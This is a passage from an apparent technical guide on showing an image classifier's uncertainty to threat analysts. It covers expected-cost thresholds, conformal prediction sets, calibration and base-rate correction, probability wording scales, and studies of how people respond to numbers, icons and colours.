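If a check that finds a launcher also incurs a loss *c*, the right-hand side becomes w / (w + m − c). For the vehicle, setting *c* to 1 only moves the cut-off from 1/21 to 1/20.

Adding the score to the single result doesn't solve the analyst's problem. From "truck, 0.55" she can infer that the other categories share 0.45, but not how much of that is the launcher's. Without knowing the launcher's share, she could safely skip the check only if truck scored at least 20/21, or about 95%.

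Field and Darling give the example of a filter for malicious websites, with made-up costs. Allowing a malicious site costs 20, blocking a legitimate one costs 5, and blocking a malicious one costs 1. Blocking has the lower expected cost once the probability that the site is malicious exceeds 5/24, or about 21%. A display that showed only the most likely result would label the site "benign" until that probability reached 50%.

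With more than two actions, the best one may not match any likely category. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical classifier that judges injuries from aerial pictures of a disaster. The table uses the example's costs for three of its four injury states. The scores are invented to match those for the vehicle. "Expectant" means unlikely to survive.

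| Action | Healthy (0.55) | Needs immediate care (0.35) | Expectant (0.10) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Send medics | 30 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Evacuate | 100 | 0 | 20 | 57 |

Sending medics is clearly best, even though someone sure that the person was healthy would do nothing, and someone sure that the person needed immediate care would order an evacuation. The imagined interface shows the operator one predicted state and one confidence value for each person. Canal and colleagues propose tuning that value to reduce the expected cost, using a model of how operators respond to it. This might improve decisions on average, but an operator who saw "healthy, 55%" still wouldn't know which states made up the other 45%.

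The costs also determine where the scores need to be accurate. Canal and colleagues give the example of a game in which a player can keep $20 or give it up to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. They calculate that the box is worth opening if the probability of finding $100 is at least 25%, although treating the $20 consistently in both outcomes gives 20%. With either cut-off, estimating 80% when the true probability is 60% doesn't change the decision, but a small error near the cut-off can. For the launcher, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.35 or 0.25, but it matters a good deal whether it is 0.03 or 0.06. Testers should therefore check calibration among vehicles with low launcher scores. They will need many labelled examples, because few of those vehicles are launchers.

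Sometimes the scores should not be trusted at all, so Field and Darling put two tests before the cost calculation. In the first, developers retrain the classifier many times on random resamples of its training data and check how confident and consistent its predictions for the item are. The second measures whether the item lies unusually far from the training examples. If either result exceeds a tolerance set in advance, the procedure ignores the classifier and ends in "take no action". That default is risky in threat work, where doing nothing can mean missing a launcher. Passing the picture to an analyst without a label would be safer.

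### How conformal prediction builds a set

A prediction set is a list of categories built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any classifier. Hullman and colleagues describe the common "split" version, which has four steps. The numbers used to illustrate them here are invented.

1. Developers set aside items whose true category they know and that they didn't use for training, for example 99 vehicles.
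2. They give each of these vehicles a misfit score, which is 1 minus the classifier's score for the true category. A truck that scored 0.90 for truck has a misfit of 0.10.
3. They sort the misfits from smallest to largest and choose a cut-off. For a 95% rate with 99 vehicles, it is the 95th smallest. In general it is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of held-out items and α the accepted error rate.
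4. For a new vehicle, they calculate the misfit that each category would have if it were the true one. The set contains every category at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the 95th misfit is 0.80. The new vehicle's misfits are 0.45 for truck, 0.65 for missile launcher and 0.90 for decoy, so the set is "truck or missile launcher". A designer who wanted a rate of only 80% would use the 80th misfit instead. If that were 0.60, the set would shrink to "truck".

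The method works because, if the new vehicle comes from the same source as the 99, its true misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling among the lowest 95. This holds even if the classifier is poor or its scores are badly calibrated, although the sets then become long. Set length also varies from item to item, so the analyst can take a long set as a sign that the item was hard for the classifier.

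### What the guarantee promises for a single case

The 95% describes how often the procedure produces a set containing the right answer over many vehicles, not the chance that this particular set contains it. In the example, the calibrated scores for truck and launcher add up to 0.90, so that chance is 90%. Hullman and colleagues report that applied papers sometimes present the guarantee as a "personalised" measure of uncertainty, which is the same mistake people often make with confidence intervals.

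For threat assessment, the more serious gap is that the guarantee applies only to the average, so it can hold even when the sets always miss the rare category. In a group of 10,000 vehicles, 100 might be launchers. If the sets contain the true category for 96% of the other 9,900 vehicles and for none of the launchers, they still reach 95% overall, but the analyst would never see "launcher" in the set for an actual launcher.

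Developers can reduce this risk by calculating a separate cut-off from held-out launchers alone. A 95% rate requires at least 19 of them. With fewer, the cut-off becomes infinite and every set includes "launcher". If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, finding 19 means labelling about 1,900 vehicles. Even then, the rate is an average over all launchers and may be much lower for those under camouflage nets.

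The guarantee also depends on the new items resembling the held-out ones. A new sensor, a change of season or an opponent's new camouflage can break the guarantee without any sign on the screen. Like the scores, a set covers only the kinds of vehicle on the classifier's list.

### How an analyst might act on a set

A set leaves the analyst to choose among its members. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might do this, and these ways lead to different decisions about the same vehicle.

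One analyst treats all members of the set as equally likely, so she gives the launcher a probability of 50% and checks. Another expects one vehicle in a hundred to be a launcher and one in a hundred to be a decoy, and uses the set only to adjust those expectations. She arrives at about 1% for the launcher, which is below the threshold of 1/21, so she doesn't check. A third compares the worst outcome of each action. Accepting "truck" could lead to a loss of 20 and checking to a loss of at most 1, so she checks.

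The third way of deciding has the best theoretical support. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that prediction sets are optimal for someone who wants the best worst-case outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) addresses the harder problem in which the outcome depends on the action chosen, and gives a justification for acting on sets when the exact probabilities are uncertain.

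However, worst-case reasoning depends heavily on where the edge of the set falls. With the cut-off at 0.80, the set includes "launcher" if its score is 0.21 but not if it is 0.19. The cautious analyst would check the first vehicle and ignore the second, although both scores are far above 1/21.

### Whether sets help people more than fixed lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports the fairest test of whether varying the length of the list helps. In a preregistered trial (one whose main analyses the researchers fixed in advance), 450 people identified either everyday objects in pictures shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in Reddit comments, or the type of thing that a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's top three categories and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers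 matched the two aids so that both contained the right answer about equally often. They told participants how often that was but showed no scores.

In all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown the top three, by a moderate 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59% with sets and 55% with the top three. Sets raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations compared with no help. The top three's gain over no help was not statistically significant for the object pictures.

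Much of the benefit seems to come from sets with only one member, where participants' accuracy was highest. On average, the sets had between 1.7 and 2.5 members. In the emotion task, a less efficient method increased the average from 2.5 to 2.8, and accuracy fell to 57%. Accuracy for sets of a given size was about the same under both methods, but the less efficient one produced fewer single-member sets. A conformal display therefore works partly by showing a single result only when the classifier is confident. Cresswell and colleagues had no group that always saw a single result, so their trial can't show whether sets are better than that.

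The sets didn't reliably save time. People shown sets were clearly faster than the other groups in the task with names, but people without help were fastest in the emotion task.

Participants chose an answer from the set about as often as the set contained the right one. For the object pictures, for example, they chose from the set 95% of the time, and it contained the right answer 94% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying size may help people better judge when to trust them. The similar rates are consistent with that but don't prove it, because someone could reject the wrong 5% of sets. Appropriate reliance would mean choosing an answer outside the set when it lacks the true category.

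For objects that the classifier recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people shown sets tended to do worse than people without help. A threat classifier may well recognise rare threats poorly too, since its training data contain few examples of them. In two of the three tasks, the classifier's top result was also more accurate than the people using its sets (67% against 59% for emotions), so people who do better with sets than without help may still do worse than the classifier alone.

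### Whether people should be free to leave the set

In Cresswell's trial, participants could choose any answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the effect of restricting that choice. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76% of the time and the classifier 85%. In the strict version of the aid, participants had to pick a category from the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose from the remaining categories.

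The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive coverage level (the rate at which the sets are built to contain the true category), even though it guarantees an error whenever the set lacks that category. People with the "Other" option probably left sets that contained the true category more often than they found it outside sets that didn't.

The study also offers a better way to choose the coverage level than settling on 95% by convention. With 120 held-out pictures there are 120 possible cut-offs, and testing each one on people would take a very long time. But the sets are nested, so a set with higher coverage contains every category in a set with lower coverage. Presumably, someone who finds the right category in a long set would also find it in a shorter one that still contained it, and someone who misses it in a short set would also miss it in a longer one. Each answer therefore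 provides information about many cut-offs. This assumption can't be verified for an individual, but on average people were more accurate with shorter sets, except for very easy pictures.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez look for the cut-off that makes people right most often, which treats all errors as equally serious. A team searching for launchers would instead have to minimize the expected harm from errors, and might end up with longer sets.

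A strict design can also harm people who would have been right without it. For example, an analyst may recognise a launcher but be unable to enter it because the set contains only "truck". *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) proposes a way to keep such cases below a chosen limit. Under a similar assumption about shorter sets, the method can estimate the harm from answers that people gave without any aid, by counting the cases in which the person was right and the set would have left out the true category. If people alone are right 76% of the time and the sets omit the true category for 5% of items, the harm is about 4% of items, or less if the omitted items are harder than average. Using data from two studies with people, Straitouri and colleagues found that settings that improved accuracy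 also caused more harm. Few agencies are likely to accept such harm in exchange for higher average accuracy.

### What happens with unfamiliar items

Classifiers used in threat work regularly have to process pictures unlike those they were trained on. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, studied this problem with 600 people, who each labelled 16 pictures using 1,000 possible categories. A quarter of the participants had no help, and the others saw either the classifier's most likely result, its top ten or a conformal set. Four of the 16 pictures were similar to the classifier's training data, and the other 12 were corrupted with heavy blur, snow or frost.

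Overall, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the single result, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. The three kinds of help had similar overall results, but there were large differences between kinds of picture. "Hard" here means hard for the classifier.

| Pictures | Average set size | Single result | Top ten | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
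| Corrupted, easy | 5 to 28 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

When the classifier was reliable, a single result worked at least as well as the other displays, and longer lists only hindered people. For the easy corrupted pictures, all three displays always contained the right answer, yet people shown sets did worst. For hard familiar pictures, accuracy with sets fell from 74% to 53% when the average set grew from 8 members to about 51. Most of the wrong answers from people shown sets came when the set contained the right category.

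The third row comes closest to measuring overreliance, because the single result was wrong for every picture in it. People who saw that result were right 17% of the time, compared with 24% for people without help. The wrong label seems to have misled some people who would otherwise have found the answer, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap slightly. People shown sets did much better on these pictures because the sets grew until they usually contained the correct label.

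For the pictures in the last row, people without help were right 52% of the time. Showing them a single result or the top ten made them less accurate, and showing them a set made no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it may be best to withhold predictions for such pictures, which supports passing an item to the analyst without a label when the classifier is unreliable on that kind of item.

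The experiment may make sets look somewhat better than they are. The sets for the hard corrupted pictures chosen for the experiment contained the right answer 90% of the time, even though the conformal guarantee no longer applied. In other samples of corrupted pictures, the figure was usually about 80%. Blur and snow are also accidental, whereas an opponent who disguises a launcher as a truck may lead the classifier to score "truck" with high confidence. The set would then be small and leave out "launcher".

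The comparison is also somewhat confounded, because the single result and the top ten came with scores and the sets did not. People shown the top ten or a set took slightly longer than those shown a single result, which is consistent with the argument for showing a single result where speed matters.

All three experiments recruited members of the public through Prolific, an online platform, rather than professional analysts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call their participants "experts", but acknowledge that they had no domain experts and that a study of that size with domain experts would be expensive (theirs cost £7,150). Imagery analysts know what a launcher looks like, so they may be better at choosing from a set and at noticing when the right answer is missing. But Cresswell's participants saw the correct answer after every item, help that analysts rarely get.

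### Letting the costs decide what appears

An interface could use the expected-cost rule to combine the speed of a single result with some protection against its main fault. It would show the most likely category and add any other category whose probability is above that category's own cut-off. The example vehicle would appear as "truck, possible missile launcher", and most vehicles would appear as "truck".

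A conformal set can leave out a label that the cost-based display shows. If a vehicle scores 0.85 for truck, 0.10 for launcher and 0.05 for decoy, and the misfit cut-off is 0.80, the conformal set contains only "truck". The cost-based display also shows the launcher, because its score of 0.10 is about twice the threshold of 1/21.

None of the experiments above tested such a display, and it depends on good calibration at low scores. It can also create a lot of work. Among vehicles right at the cut-off, the analyst makes 20 needless checks for every launcher she finds. If she is short of time, each of those checks keeps her from opening something else, so it should count for more than 1. If it counts for 5, the cut-off rises from 4.8% to 20%. The vehicle with a launcher score of 0.10 would then appear as a plain truck, while the one with 0.35 would keep its warning.

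## Expressing the classifier's confidence in numbers, words and pictures

A display that adds "possible missile launcher" whenever the launcher's probability exceeds 4.8% works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, so developers have to check the scores against outcomes before an interface presents them as probabilities. The designer can then show the probability as a number, a word or a picture. In several experiments, people made different decisions when the same probability was shown in different forms.

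### Checking scores against outcomes

The check requires labelled items that the developers didn't use for training. They run the classifier on these items, sort them into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of items that really belong to the category. For 1,000 vehicles, an invented check of the launcher score might give these results:

| Launcher score | Vehicles | Average score | Actual launchers | Gap |
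|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.08 | 12 (2%) | 6 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 24 (16%) | 14 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 31 (31%) | 19 points |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.70 | 40 (50%) | 20 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 70 | 0.90 | 56 (80%) | 10 points |

This classifier's scores are too high in every bin. Of the vehicles it scores at around 0.70, only half are launchers. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the true rate were 70%, a bin of 80 vehicles would usually contain between 60% and 80% launchers. In a bin of eight vehicles, finding four launchers would be very weak evidence that the scores are too high.

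Developers often summarise such a table by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (items in bin / all items) × |average score − actual share|

Here the result is about 10 points. That average is a poor guide to low scores. In the lowest bin, the gap is only 6 points, but the average score is four times the actual share. The bin also mixes scores of 0.01 with scores of 0.19, so it can't show whether a score of 0.05 is right. A team that acts at 4.8% needs narrower bins around that value.

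A classifier can be well calibrated and still not be useful. The 1,000 vehicles include 163 launchers, so a program that gave every vehicle a score of 0.163 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell launchers from other vehicles. Testers therefore also need to know how well the scores separate the two.

### Repairing the scores

Developers can repair miscalibrated scores without retraining the classifier. The simplest repair is a look-up table that replaces each score with the share of positive cases in its bin, so a score of 0.70 becomes 0.50 if half the cases in that bin are positive. Isotonic regression, a more flexible version, fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises.

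Another common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by a constant *T* before the softmax formula turns them into scores:

score of category *i* = e^(z_i / T) / (e^(z_1 / T) + e^(z_2 / T) + … + e^(z_k / T))

Developers pick the *T* that gives the highest overall probability to the true categories of the labelled items. A value above 1 makes the scores less extreme but keeps the categories in the same order. With *T* = 2, the long vehicle from the first worked example would score 0.40 for cargo lorry instead of 0.52, and 0.33 for missile launcher instead of 0.35. Its score for crane would rise from 0.10 to 0.18, and its score for bus from 0.03 to 0.10.

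A single constant needs relatively few labelled items, but it can't correct a fault that affects only launchers. A look-up table for the launcher score can correct such a fault if the labelled set contains enough launchers. With either method, developers should test the repaired scores on a separate set of items, because a repair usually looks better on the items they fitted it to.

### When new items differ from the old ones

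Recalibration and prediction sets work only while new items resemble the labelled ones. If developers choose *T* from summer pictures, it may be wrong for vehicles covered in snow. A classifier can also give a very high score to a picture unlike anything in its training data, and temperature scaling adjusts that score with the same *T* it uses for familiar pictures.

Machine-learning models often get worse over time. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, cites research in which this happened in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from the training data.

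A team can detect the drift by labelling a random sample of recent items at regular intervals and filling in the bins again. The sample has to include unflagged items, because otherwise developers can't find out whether the classifier's low scores are right. If the check shows that the probabilities are wrong for one kind of item, and there are too few new labels to correct them again, the interface should stop showing a probability for that kind of item.

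### Correcting for the base rate

Arithmetic alone can correct one common mismatch. Developers often train a classifier on a collection with a much higher proportion of threats than the stream it will screen, because it learns little from a collection with hardly any. Suppose half the training items were threats and the scores are well calibrated for that mix. In the analyst's stream, 1% of items are threats, and one item scores 0.70. The correction uses odds, the chance that an item is a threat divided by the chance that it isn't.

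1. The score's odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33 to 1.
2. The odds in the training collection were 0.50 / 0.50, or 1. Dividing 2.33 by 1 leaves 2.33, which measures how strongly the item's own features point to a threat.
3. The odds in the analyst's stream are 0.01 / 0.99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by 2.33 gives 0.0236.
4. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.0236 / 1.0236, or about 2.3%.

With *s* for the score, *t* for the share of threats in training and *b* for the base rate in the stream, the general formula is

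corrected odds = s / (1 − s) × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)]

For the same classifier and stream, other scores change as follows:

| Score shown | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.70 | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

The correction can reverse a decision. With the launcher's cut-off of 4.8%, an analyst who sees 70% will check, and one who sees 2.3% will move on. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a needless check, the cut-off would be about 1%, and both should check.

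The formula assumes that only the mix of items has changed. Threats in the stream must look like those in the training collection, and the same goes for harmless items. The formula also requires the share of training items that were threats. If that share had been 20%, a score of 0.70 would become 8.6%.

The base rate is often a guess. If it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the corrected probability for a score of 0.70 is between 1.2% and 4.5%, and the interface should show that range. Developers who have already recalibrated the scores on items from the analyst's own stream must not also apply the formula, because that would turn a correct 70% into 2.3%.

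### What "confidence: 70%" can mean

Even a correct probability can mislead if the interface labels it "confidence". Analysts use that word for the quality of their evidence, and developers use it for the classifier's score. People who read the result later may interpret either one as the chance of an attack.

| Quantity | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | Launcher score of 0.70 | The picture, the training data and any repair |
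| Likelihood of an event | A 10% chance that the unit will fire within a week | Everything known about the unit's abilities and intentions |
| Analyst's confidence | Low, with one blurred picture and no second source | The amount and quality of the evidence |

Any of these can be high when another is not. Someone who has tested a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst might think an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it relies on a single informant. And a high launcher score doesn't make an attack likely if the launcher has been in the same shed for ten years.

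American and British standards separate likelihood from confidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick for likelihood and a separate Analytical Confidence Rating for the evidence. An interface can do the same by labelling the corrected number "estimated chance that this is a launcher" and leaving the confidence field for the analyst to fill in.

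### Turning a probability into a word

Both countries' standards tie each word to a range of probabilities:

| Directive 203 | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
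| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

On either scale, the item's raw score of 0.70 in the base-rate example translates to a "likely" threat. After the correction, the right phrase is "almost no chance" or "remote chance".

The scales suit broad judgements better than a classifier's output. The UK yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges, so a program that calculates 22% has no word for it and must round up or down. The bigger problem in threat screening is that most corrected probabilities are below 5%, where one phrase covers both an ordinary item at 1% and a suspicious one at 4.9%, which is already above the launcher's cut-off. Numbers are better for sorting and checking individual items, while the words become useful when an analyst writes the assessment.

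The meaning of probability words also depends on which scale the reader has in mind. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes an older American scale of seven equal steps, on which "remote" covered anything up to 14%. The Defense Intelligence Agency's system had 34 terms, and its 2015 guidance ruled out percentages.

### How officials respond to numbers

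Some intelligence professionals object that percentages make a subjective judgement look more rigorous than it is, and so might encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman and colleagues tested this objection with 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers on advanced courses, and about 3,000 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposal for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. One group read probabilities as words, such as "likely", and the other as numbers, such as 65%. Both groups then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

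Numbers didn't make people more willing to act than words did. Among online participants, numbers lowered average support for acting by 0.45 points. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostage rescue, support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 officials at the National War College, however, support fell by only 0.10 points overall, which was not statistically significant.

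So Friedman and colleagues have good evidence that numbers don't encourage rash action, but not that numbers improve decisions. The scenarios were fictional and had no correct answer, and hesitation can also be a mistake. The numbers also came from imaginary human analysts who stressed that their judgements were subjective, and a percentage from a computer might seem more authoritative.

The second experiment showed a drawback to having people produce the numbers themselves. Participants estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, using either a percentage or one of seven words. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared distance between the estimate and the outcome, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false.

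The officials' scores were 14% worse with percentages than with words, mainly because their estimates were more extreme when they used percentages. Those estimates were 26 percentage points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 for estimates in words. The size of the gap in scores depended on how the researchers converted words into numbers, and it was 8% when they used Directive 203's scale. Among participants with better than median accuracy, there was no significant difference between percentages and words.

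An interface that asks analysts to type their own percentage therefore risks making the less skilled ones overconfident. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct this, and they suspect their results overstate the problem for professional analysts. They cite an evaluation of real intelligence estimates in which analysts were, if anything, underconfident.

### Icon arrays in a wildfire

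A picture can make a probability easier to grasp. The icon array, common in medicine, shows 10 or 100 small symbols, some of them coloured to represent the risk. In *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* (2023), Matzen, Howell and colleagues compared such arrays with plain frequencies like "60 in 100". The study was part of Sandia's research on how people read uncertain outputs.

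Participants imagined living in a cabin near a wildfire. In each round they saw the chance that the cabin would burn, chose to stay or leave, and learned what happened. A correct choice earned five cents, leaving cost two cents, and staying in a cabin that burned cost ten. With *p* for the chance of fire, the expected earnings in cents are

leaving: 5p − 2

staying: 5(1 − p) − 10p

Staying and leaving have equal expected earnings at a 35% risk, so participants who wanted to earn the most should have left at any higher risk, however the risk was displayed. Across two experiments, only four of the 98 participants made consistent choices in all formats, and one of those four followed the most profitable rule.

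Participants left more often when they saw icons than when they saw numbers, mainly at moderate risk. At a risk of 41–42%, they left 42% of the time when the coloured icons were grouped in rows and 60% of the time when the coloured icons were scattered at random. They decided in about two seconds, too little time to count 100 icons, so they probably overestimated how many of the scattered icons were burning.

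Small changes in risk also had large effects. With grouped icons, participants left 25% of the time when the risk was 38–39%, and 42% of the time when it was 41–42% and the coloured icons had just started a new row. Leaving was the better choice in both cases. The scattered icons made people overestimate the risk, which brought them closer to the right decision here only because the payments happened to reward leaving. At a risk of 30%, the same overestimate would cost them money.

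An earlier wildfire experiment by Cheong and colleagues, which Matzen and colleagues used as their model, had the opposite result. Participants left more often, and more often correctly, with numbers than with maps, but under time pressure they did significantly worse with numbers. Some of the disagreement between the two experiments may arise because maps and icon arrays are different kinds of picture, but it still means that nobody can assume pictures always make people more cautious.

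Friedman's participants were less inclined to act when they saw numbers, and so were Sandia's. But Friedman's results don't settle whether numbers make people more cautious, because that depends on whether acting is the riskier option. Acting meant sending soldiers into danger in the hostage scenario and escaping from danger in the wildfire scenario.

### Finer ranges and darker colours

The designer must also decide how precise the probability should be. In her 2022 talk, Matzen described wildfire experiments that divided the risk into three, six or nine ranges. A house with a 38% risk falls in the 10–40% range when there are three ranges, and in the 30–40% range when there are nine. If the cut-off for leaving is 35%, the coarse range is a poor guide because it includes many owners who should stay and some who should leave. With nine ranges, only owners in the 30–40% range face this problem.

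Evidence is mixed on whether more specific information makes people more cautious. Matzen concluded in the talk that it tends to, for example when people see "61 out of 100" instead of "6 out of 10". But in the published icon experiment, participants left less often when shown 100 grouped icons than when shown 10, perhaps because they noticed the larger number of safe houses.

Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005), in *Displaying uncertainty*, reported that people performed better in a simulated share-buying task when the information was given in finer steps, and that it made little difference whether it came as blurred icons, phrases or numbers. Matzen and colleagues describe the same work differently, emphasising that people spread their risk more with visual displays. A designer does not need to rely on either account if no range straddles the point at which the decision changes.

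Colour can also distort the message. According to a supplement by Matzen and Tuft, Sandia's map experiments compared text with maps that used hue, contours, transparency or a palette designed for uncertain data. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that people left less often when transparency represented the risk, whatever the hue. Adding strong borders only partly removed the effect.

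A follow-up, *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025), presented evidence that people read darker areas as more dangerous. Classifier displays that fade a box or heat map as the score falls could therefore mislead analysts. An object with a 10% probability of being a launcher may deserve a check, but a pale outline could make it look negligible.

### Confidence ratings on individual items

Wildfire experiments show how people read a probability, but participants had no other evidence to weigh against it. An analyst can usually see the item, and the classifier's rating should help her decide how closely to examine it.

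Jones, Trumbo and colleagues tested this at Sandia with a visual search task, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*. They compared an algorithm that gave appropriate confidence ratings with four others, whose ratings were random, too high, too low or absent. Random ratings probably harmed performance. Ratings that were appropriate, too high or too low were probably better than no ratings at keeping people accurate over time, but people did no better with appropriate ratings than with ratings that were too high or too low.

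This is probably because participants used the ratings mainly to compare items. An algorithm that overstates its confidence everywhere can still give its best guesses the highest ratings, whereas random ratings lose this order. In a search task, it may be enough to know which items deserve a second look, but an analyst who must decide whether a probability is above or below 4.8% needs calibrated ratings.

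*Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024) fits this explanation. Online participants used a model to help forecast college admissions in easier and harder versions of the task, with the model's uncertainty shown in one of two forms. They were more likely to match their reliance to the model's uncertainty when it was shown as ordered categories than when it was shown in the other form. Their reliance also depended on the task's difficulty. Forecasting admissions is very different from threat work, but the result supports sorting a long queue of alerts into ordered categories, such as high, medium and low priority.

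In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) asked 36 soldiers in a virtual street to decide from an approaching figure's camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. They analysed data from 29 of the soldiers. In one condition, the figure had only a box around it. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy, updated ten times a second.

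Neither display changed the overall error rate much, but both changed the kind of error that soldiers made with distant figures in unambiguous camouflage. With the box alone, soldiers were careful about answering "enemy", and these answers were wrong about 18% of the time, compared with 38% for "friendly". With the dots, "enemy" answers were wrong about 33% of the time and "friendly" answers 37%. The uncertainty ranges for the two "enemy" error rates overlap, but Gardony and colleagues found that soldiers also lost this caution with the bar.

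They conclude that soldiers trusted the display more when they couldn't see the figure well. However, the simulation made the display's estimates less accurate and more uncertain for distant figures, so the soldiers seem to have relied on it more when it was less accurate. A coding error made the response times unusable, so it is unknown whether the displays slowed the soldiers down.

A flickering row of dots is also hard to interpret for someone who answers in about three seconds. The designer could have withheld the estimate until it was accurate enough to help.

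### What officials asked for

For the Alan Turing Institute's report, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They also gave 16 senior British officials fictitious classifier outputs in an exercise based on an election security scenario.

All the officials wanted strong assurance that the model worked and were uneasy about outputs nobody could interpret. They asked for other intelligence to corroborate the outputs. They were more willing to believe that AI could identify an event than that it could determine its cause. They treated its output as a reason to investigate, not as sufficient grounds for drastic action.

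Participants disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A few wanted to know how developers had trained and evaluated the model and where else it had been used. Others couldn't follow that discussion, and one said that knowing so little about AI had left them unable to decide. Participants also wanted an expert in the room and a briefing beforehand.

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered report, with a plain assessment for everyone and technical information on request. For the item in the base-rate example, the top layer might read "about 23 in 1,000 items like this are threats, compared with 10 in 1,000 overall". The layer below could hold the calibration table, the date of the last check and the assumed base rate. The raw score of 0.70 also belongs there, because at the top it would distract readers from the corrected figure.

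Their proposal for combining the technical measures is less convincing. Analysts would use error rates and information about sources to rate the model's accuracy and its past consistency, then combine the two ratings into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would influence both the yardstick word they choose and their statement of analytical confidence. But a properly calibrated probability already reflects how often the classifier is wrong, so an analyst who lowers it again because the model is inaccurate counts the same weakness twice. Doubts about whether the calibration check still applies belong in the confidence statement.

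Officials in an exercise may ask for more assurance than they would under pressure, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people can behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Showing uncertainty may also reduce trust. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier opinion as divided on this. People in that study trusted maps less when the maps showed the limits of the data, according to ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026). Some loss of trust is appropriate for a classifier whose flags are mostly false alarms, so avoiding that loss is a poor reason to hide the uncertainty.

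There is less evidence about working analysts. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, summarise an experiment on intelligence analysts by Dhami and colleagues. The analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in probability with words than with visual displays, but they interpreted every format inconsistently.

In a study of large general-purpose models, Dreslin and Baweja of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plan to interview analysts at four American national laboratories and show them AI outputs that express uncertainty in different ways. When they published the design in July 2025, an ethics board was still reviewing it and the interviews had not begun. Interviews can show which formats analysts prefer and how they interpret them, but testing whether a format leads analysts to accept fewer wrong outputs would require the controlled experiment that Dreslin and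 Baweja suggest as a later step.

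## Carrying the result into a threat assessment through structured inputs

To tell a decision-maker whether a military unit is preparing to attack, the analyst has to make at least one inference beyond the classifier's probability for one vehicle. She often records that inference on a form or in a database, where "launcher, 0.70" easily becomes "launcher".

### Keeping the uncertainty in the next step

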